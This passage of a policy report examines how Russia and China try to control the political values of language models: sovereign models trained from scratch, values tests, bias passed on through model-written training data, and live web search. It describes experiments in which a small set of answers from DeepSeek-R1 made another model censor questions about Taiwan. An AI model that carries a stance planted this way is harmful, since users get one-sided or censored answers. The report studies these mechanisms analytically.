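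But the two governments' accounts don't always agree. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a border island in 1969, and each side blamed the other. A Qwen-based model could pass every question on patriotism and the Second World War and still give the Chinese version of that battle. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe an earlier plan for the assessment, in which laboratories would try to bypass a model's safeguards. That would be a better way to find views that fine-tuning had only hidden.

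The Russian government's best response is to require models that Russian companies train from scratch, as its rules for sovereign status do. Training such models is becoming more realistic. In September 2026 Yandex announced a model with 80 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch on 18 trillion tokens, according to RT's *«Яндекс» создал суверенную языковую модель Alice AI Foundation* (2026). Yandex has published the parameters, so outsiders can compare them with Qwen's. The digital development minister expects to register at least two sovereign models in spring 2027, according to Tserkovny's *Весной 2027 года в России зарегистрируют как минимум две суверенные модели ИИ* (2026).

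Training from scratch removes Alibaba's influence through the parameters, but it is expensive for a country under export controls. bne IntelliNews puts the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, compared with planned capital spending of at least $635 billion in 2026 by four American companies. Training from scratch also doesn't keep out foreign text. Since Russia withdrew its data rule, developers of sovereign models can use as much text from the foreign web as they like, and 18 trillion tokens probably include a great deal of it.

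Many Russian businesses don't use a Russian model, so a values test for Russian models doesn't affect them. On Yandex's platform for business customers, the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek processed almost 35% of all tokens in the first half of 2026, while Yandex's own models processed 54%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026).

### Text that other models wrote

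A model can also pick up a foreign model's values by being trained on its answers. Suppose a company in Beijing has an American model write 100,000 pieces of advice about work and family to use as training data. None mentions politics, so they all pass a keyword filter. But the advice may consistently favor adult children's own wishes over their parents', and the new model could learn that preference.

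Omissions are just as hard to filter out. A Chinese model's account of a protest may leave out the deaths yet contain no false statements. If a foreign developer used that account as training text, ordinary checks for errors or toxic language would not catch the omission.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how easily a stance spreads this way. The 30 stock answers that Naseh and colleagues took from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to make another model censor questions about Taiwan. CTGT trained a model on DeepSeek's outputs and found that it didn't inherit the censorship. Naseh and colleagues chose answers that expressed the stance openly, which may explain much of the difference. Neither experiment tested whether subtler preferences spread through text on harmless subjects.

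Current rules cover model-written text only loosely. GB/T 45654 counts data a company produces itself as "self-collected", and assessors check at least 1,000 self-collected items for records such as time and source. The standard doesn't explicitly require the company to name the model that wrote a text. It is also unclear whether an American model's answers count as foreign data if the company generated them on a server in Beijing.

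A regulator could require developers to record which model wrote each text and to use only approved models. Developers could easily comply for text they generate themselves, but not reliably for web pages, where chatbots' answers appear without labels, as in the pages DeepSeek collected. In Russia, the approved model might be built on Qwen, in which case it would pass on whatever it had inherited from Qwen.

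### Live search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Software sends a query to a search engine and copies passages from the results into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. GB/T 45654 defines training data as data that "serve directly as input for model training", so its corpus rules don't cover these passages, though the rules on answers still apply.

Search can defeat even a thorough exclusion rule, because a model can use facts it never learned in training, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model did with passages in its prompt. In the defence minister example, a chatbot with search could report his arrest on Tuesday morning without retraining. It might repeat the charge of treason or describe a power struggle, depending on what the search returned.

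Search is a much smaller problem for a government that already controls the web. China blocks many foreign sites and censors domestic ones, so a chatbot that uses a Chinese search engine mostly finds text that censors have allowed. Search may even help the government, since the chatbot can pick up a new official line as soon as state media publish it.

A regulator could restrict chatbots to a list of approved sources. Russia's Ruwiki, an online encyclopedia that removes criticism of the government and reports of torture in prisons (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2024), is one candidate for such a list. The list would work well on a company's own service, because the operator decides which pages the model can read and can change the list at any time. But the chatbot would be less useful, since it couldn't answer questions about anything the approved sources leave out.

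The list wouldn't bind people who run an open-weight model themselves, since they can connect it to any search engine. A government could have developers train the model to distrust foreign news, but users could retrain it.
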